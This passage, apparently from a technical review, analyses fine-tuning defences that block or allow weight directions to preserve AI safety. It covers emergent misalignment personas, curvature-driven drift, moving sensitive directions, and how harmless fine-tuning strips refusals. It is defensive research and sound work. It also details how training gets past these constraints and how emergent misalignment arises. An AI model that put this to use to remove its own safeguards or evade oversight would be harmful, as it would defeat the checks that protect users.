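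One possible reason is that the persona subspace came from activations, and the weight changes that produce those activations may lie in different directions. So the paper also tests a second blocklist, made from eight directions shared by the weight updates of models that had become misaligned. Blocking these lowered the rate only from 22.6% to 20.9%. On a more sensitive measure, which compares the probabilities of misaligned and aligned answers, the block had 3.6 times the effect of blocking random directions. This result is borderline, with a p-value of 0.033 or 0.052 depending on how the analysis groups the prompts. The block also greatly weakened the model's ability to portray a bad character on request, but blocking random directions did not.

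Removing the persona directions from the weights after training did not work either. Adding the persona to the activations made the edited model misaligned at the same strength as the unedited one. About 97% of the persona's activity still lay in the subspace the edit was supposed to clear.

Some methods leave ways around their constraint by design. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) adds a loss term that penalises the squared movement of a model's activations along a safety direction, averaged over selected layers. The term does not directly penalise movement perpendicular to that direction, which leaves room for useful learning but also for any unsafe change that doesn't involve the chosen direction.

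Pushing against an unwanted trait during training can make it stronger. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered a model with 7 billion weights away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning. Misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, whereas steering with a random vector of the same length lowered it. Each condition was run only once. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the rise to training compensating for the subtraction. Suppose fitting the bad data requires a persona activation of 3, and the steering subtracts 2. The weights then have to supply 5, and the full 5 remains if the steering stops.

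Preventative steering adds the trait during training so that this compensation works against it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu take the method from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025).

### When the training path bends

Springer and colleagues predict that early damage to safety grows with the fourth power of training time under three conditions, which they call the alignment instability condition:

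- safety depends strongly on a few directions in weight space and hardly at all on the rest;
- the task gradient starts out nearly perpendicular to those sensitive directions;
- the curvature of the task loss turns the gradient towards them as the weights move.

Two weights are enough to show how this works. Suppose that safety depends only on $x$, with damage $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, and that the task loss is $-y - xy$. At the starting point $(0, 0)$, the task gradient is $(0, -1)$, so training moves only $y$. But as $y$ grows, the gradient gains a part along $x$. After a short time $t$, $y$ is about $t$ and $x$ is about $t^2/2$. The damage is then

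$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{t^4}{8}$$

The general result gives a lower limit on movement into the sensitive subspace:

$$\lVert F^{1/2} P(\theta(t) - \theta_0)\rVert \geq \frac{\gamma}{2}t^2 - c\,\varepsilon t - O(t^3)$$

$P$ projects onto the sensitive subspace, and the Fisher information $F$ weights each movement by its effect on safe answers. The number $\gamma$ measures how strongly curvature turns the path, $\varepsilon$ limits the initial overlap between the gradient and the subspace, and $c$ is a constant. Squaring the $t^2$ term gives the fourth-power law.

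The proof has a gap at this last step because the formula for the damage has an error of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. The law holds in the two-weight example, where the damage formula is exact, but the proof does not establish it for language models.

The experiments do not test the law either, because they compare finished models instead of tracking the damage over time. They also give little support to the claim that damage is inevitable. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 for harmfulness on a 1-to-5 scale before fine-tuning, and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or 100 math problems. The same kind of math training raised the score of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to 3.63.

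The theorem also applies only to training without projection. In the example, blocking $x$ at every step would keep it at zero however much the gradient turned. A curved training path therefore gets past a check of the first gradient, but not past a constraint that removes exactly the part of every update that lies in a fixed subspace.

### When the sensitive directions move

A fixed blocklist is more vulnerable if the sensitive directions themselves change. Suppose now that the damage is

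$$\frac{1}{2}\left(x - \frac{y^2}{2}\right)^2$$

At $(0, 0)$, a small change in $x$ does measurable harm and a small change in $y$ does almost none, so a developer blocks $x$. Training then moves $y$ to $t$ while $x$ stays at zero. The update never breaks the rule, but the damage is $t^4/8$, the same as in the unprotected example. The blocklist is out of date because moving $y$ changes the sensitive direction from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -y)$.

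In an appendix, Springer and colleagues consider subspaces that move. They assume that the Fisher information changes gradually, so the sensitive subspace turns at most in proportion to the distance the weights have travelled. Over a short time, both the distance and the turn can grow in proportion to $t$, so their combined effect can grow with $t^2$, as fast as the drift from curvature.

This changes the main term of their lower limit to $(\gamma/2 - \rho)t^2$, where $\rho$ reflects the rotation. The limit is useful only if $\gamma > 2\rho$, so the paper's stated condition, $\gamma > \rho$, is too weak. The appendix also covers only unprojected training. Springer and colleagues are right to warn that a projection has to follow a moving subspace. The example above shows that a fixed projection can fail, but the paper doesn't prove that it must.

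*When Safety Routing Breaks*, from September 2026, measures how sensitivity changes in real models. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 refusals, after which no harmful request on their benchmark succeeded. After they fine-tuned all its weights on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, 59.6% succeeded. In one matrix of the final layer, refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to change along the most sensitive direction, compared with only 1.2 times for a model trained on science questions.

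Their explanation is that safety training connects the model's recognition of a harmful request to a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this connection in the last layers but leaves the recognition intact. There is good evidence that the recognition survives. Starting each reply with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the success rate of harmful requests from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights, and training on ten safety examples lowered it to zero.

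The evidence that the last layers cause the failure is weaker. The sensitivity measure uses the gradient of the probability of a refusal, which tends to grow when a refusal is unlikely. The 11-fold increase could therefore result from the loss of refusals rather than cause it. The researchers also replaced the final layer's activations with those from before fine-tuning, which restored 96.9% of the model's preference for refusing. But the final layer's activations almost entirely determine the next word, so this replacement would work wherever the damage began.

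Avoiding examples that conflict with safety gave only limited protection. In a version of the model trained on 256 refusals, fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to 83.0%. Fine-tuning on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety still raised it to 54.2%. In the version trained on 10,000 refusals, low-conflict examples chosen by another method led to a success rate of 70.6%, higher than the 63.4% for random examples.

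Curvature is one possible reason. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* studies Pythia-70M, a very small language model, as it is trained again on ordinary pretraining data after narrow fine-tuning. It splits the change in the fine-tuned behaviour at each step into a part due to the gradients and a part due to curvature. The curvature part mattered more when narrow data made up a larger share of the fine-tuning data. So further training can erase a behaviour even if the gradients do not conflict. This is the second-order harm that remains after projection in unlearning, and it is separate from the bending of the training path.

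Limiting the update can delay the loss of refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training on 100 Alpaca examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to 11.0% with LoRA and 59.6% with full fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples, the rates were 31.2% and 67.6%.

### Evasion inside an allowlist

An allowlist leaves far fewer routes open, but training can use any route inside the trusted subspace. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, and let $U$ be an orthonormal basis for the allowlist. A small step on those examples lowers their loss by about

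$$\eta\,\lVert U^\top g_h\rVert^2$$

To prevent harmful learning completely, this has to be zero everywhere that training can go within the subspace, and not just at the start.

If the trusted directions have no special relation to the harm, the allowlist only slows harmful learning. An allowlist of 20 random directions out of 4,096 keeps about 0.5% of the gradient's energy, so harmful learning starts about 205 times more slowly. A blocklist of 20 random directions slows it by only about 0.5%. The allowlist also slows useful learning by the same factor, and if the developer trains for longer or raises the learning rate to compensate, harmful learning increases too. A subspace large enough for a useful task may also contain a way to remove refusals.

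The example with the moving sensitive direction also applies to allowlists. With only two weights, blocking $x$ is the same as allowing only $y$, and all the damage came from moving $y$. A test would find damage of about 0.00001 at $y = 0.1$ but 2 at $y = 2$. Developers should therefore test trusted directions over the distances training is likely to cover. This is practical for 20 directions but not for the millions that a blocklist does not block.

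*SafeAnchor* tests Safe LoRA over three rounds of fine-tuning, each in a different specialist field, with its projection applied after each round. Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score fell from 91.4 to 61.3, compared with 43.6 under ordinary LoRA, but its score in the three fields was lower than under ordinary LoRA, at 57.8 compared with 62.7. The loss of safety may have come through the trusted directions or through the many matrices that Safe LoRA leaves unprojected, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

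### Updating the list during training

Remeasuring the sensitive directions can close a route that opened after training began. In the two-weight example, suppose the developer updates the blocklist each time $y$ has moved by 0.1. Each update changes the permitted direction to $(y, 1)$, so $x$ rises along with $y$. When $y$ reaches 1, $x$ is 0.45, close to the harmless value of 0.5. Ten measurements reduce the damage by a factor of 100, from 0.125 without updates to 0.00125.

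*SafeAnchor* shows a smaller but clear benefit in a real model. After three fields, the safety score was 85.2 when the blocklist was updated after each field and 80.1 when the first list was kept. Performance in the fields was about the same either way. Each measurement took 12.4 minutes, and the three made up about 8% of the total running time. The projection matters more than the updates, since adding it alone to ordinary LoRA raised the safety score from 43.6 to 79.6.

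With SafeAnchor, the safety score still fell by about two points per field over a longer sequence of five fields. It ended at 81.6, compared with 54.3 for SafeGrad and 24.9 for ordinary LoRA. SafeAnchor updates its list only between fields, so it cannot adjust to changes during training on a field. Its KL loss also compares the model with its state before the current field, not with the original model, so any safety lost in earlier fields becomes part of the baseline.

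Combining lists can also discard directions that still matter. When SafeAnchor merges an old list with a new one, it gives a direction on both lists twice the weight of a direction on only one, then keeps the strongest directions that cover 90% of the total weight. Suppose that each list has eight directions, that they share six, and that the others are perpendicular. The shared directions contribute 12 units and the other four contribute one each, for a total of 16. Covering 90% takes at least 14.4 units, so SafeAnchor keeps the six shared directions and three others. It may drop an old direction that some safe behaviour still depends on. Keeping every direction would avoid this, but the blocklist would grow and leave fewer directions for learning.

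More frequent updates require more compute. Sun and colleagues measure $M$ gradients every $K$ steps to protect general ability during safety training. With two gradients every ten steps, this would add an average of 0.2 gradient calculations per step, each on a small batch, plus the computation for the projection.

Updating BLOCK-EM's list takes much more work. The first round of causal tests covers 500 features, two models and 44 prompts, which means generating and grading about 44,000 answers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found the additional features only after misalignment had returned, then started training again with the longer list. With very long lists, the model tended to learn the task less well, and a strong penalty on a long list could make training unstable.

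If the model has stopped refusing requests it should refuse, retraining may take less effort. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, 50 safety examples restored refusals even after fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples. This works because developers already know what a refusal should look like.

An allowlist needs a different kind of update. Safe LoRA takes its trusted directions from the difference between two finished models, so repeating the subtraction gives the same list. Replacing the aligned model with the current one would be worse. If $V$ is the original alignment difference and $\Delta W$ is the fine-tuning update, the new difference would be

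$$W_{\text{current}} - W_{\text{base}} = V + \Delta W$$

The allowlist would then permit whatever changes fine-tuning had just made, including harmful ones. It is safer to retest the allowed directions on the current model and remove those that have become harmful. Removing a direction prevents further movement along it but does not reverse earlier movement, so the developer may also have to undo part of the update or return to an earlier copy of the model.

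Disruption masking, the unlearning method of Sondej and colleagues, can update its allowlist of weights at every step because deciding whether to include a weight requires only the signs of two gradients.
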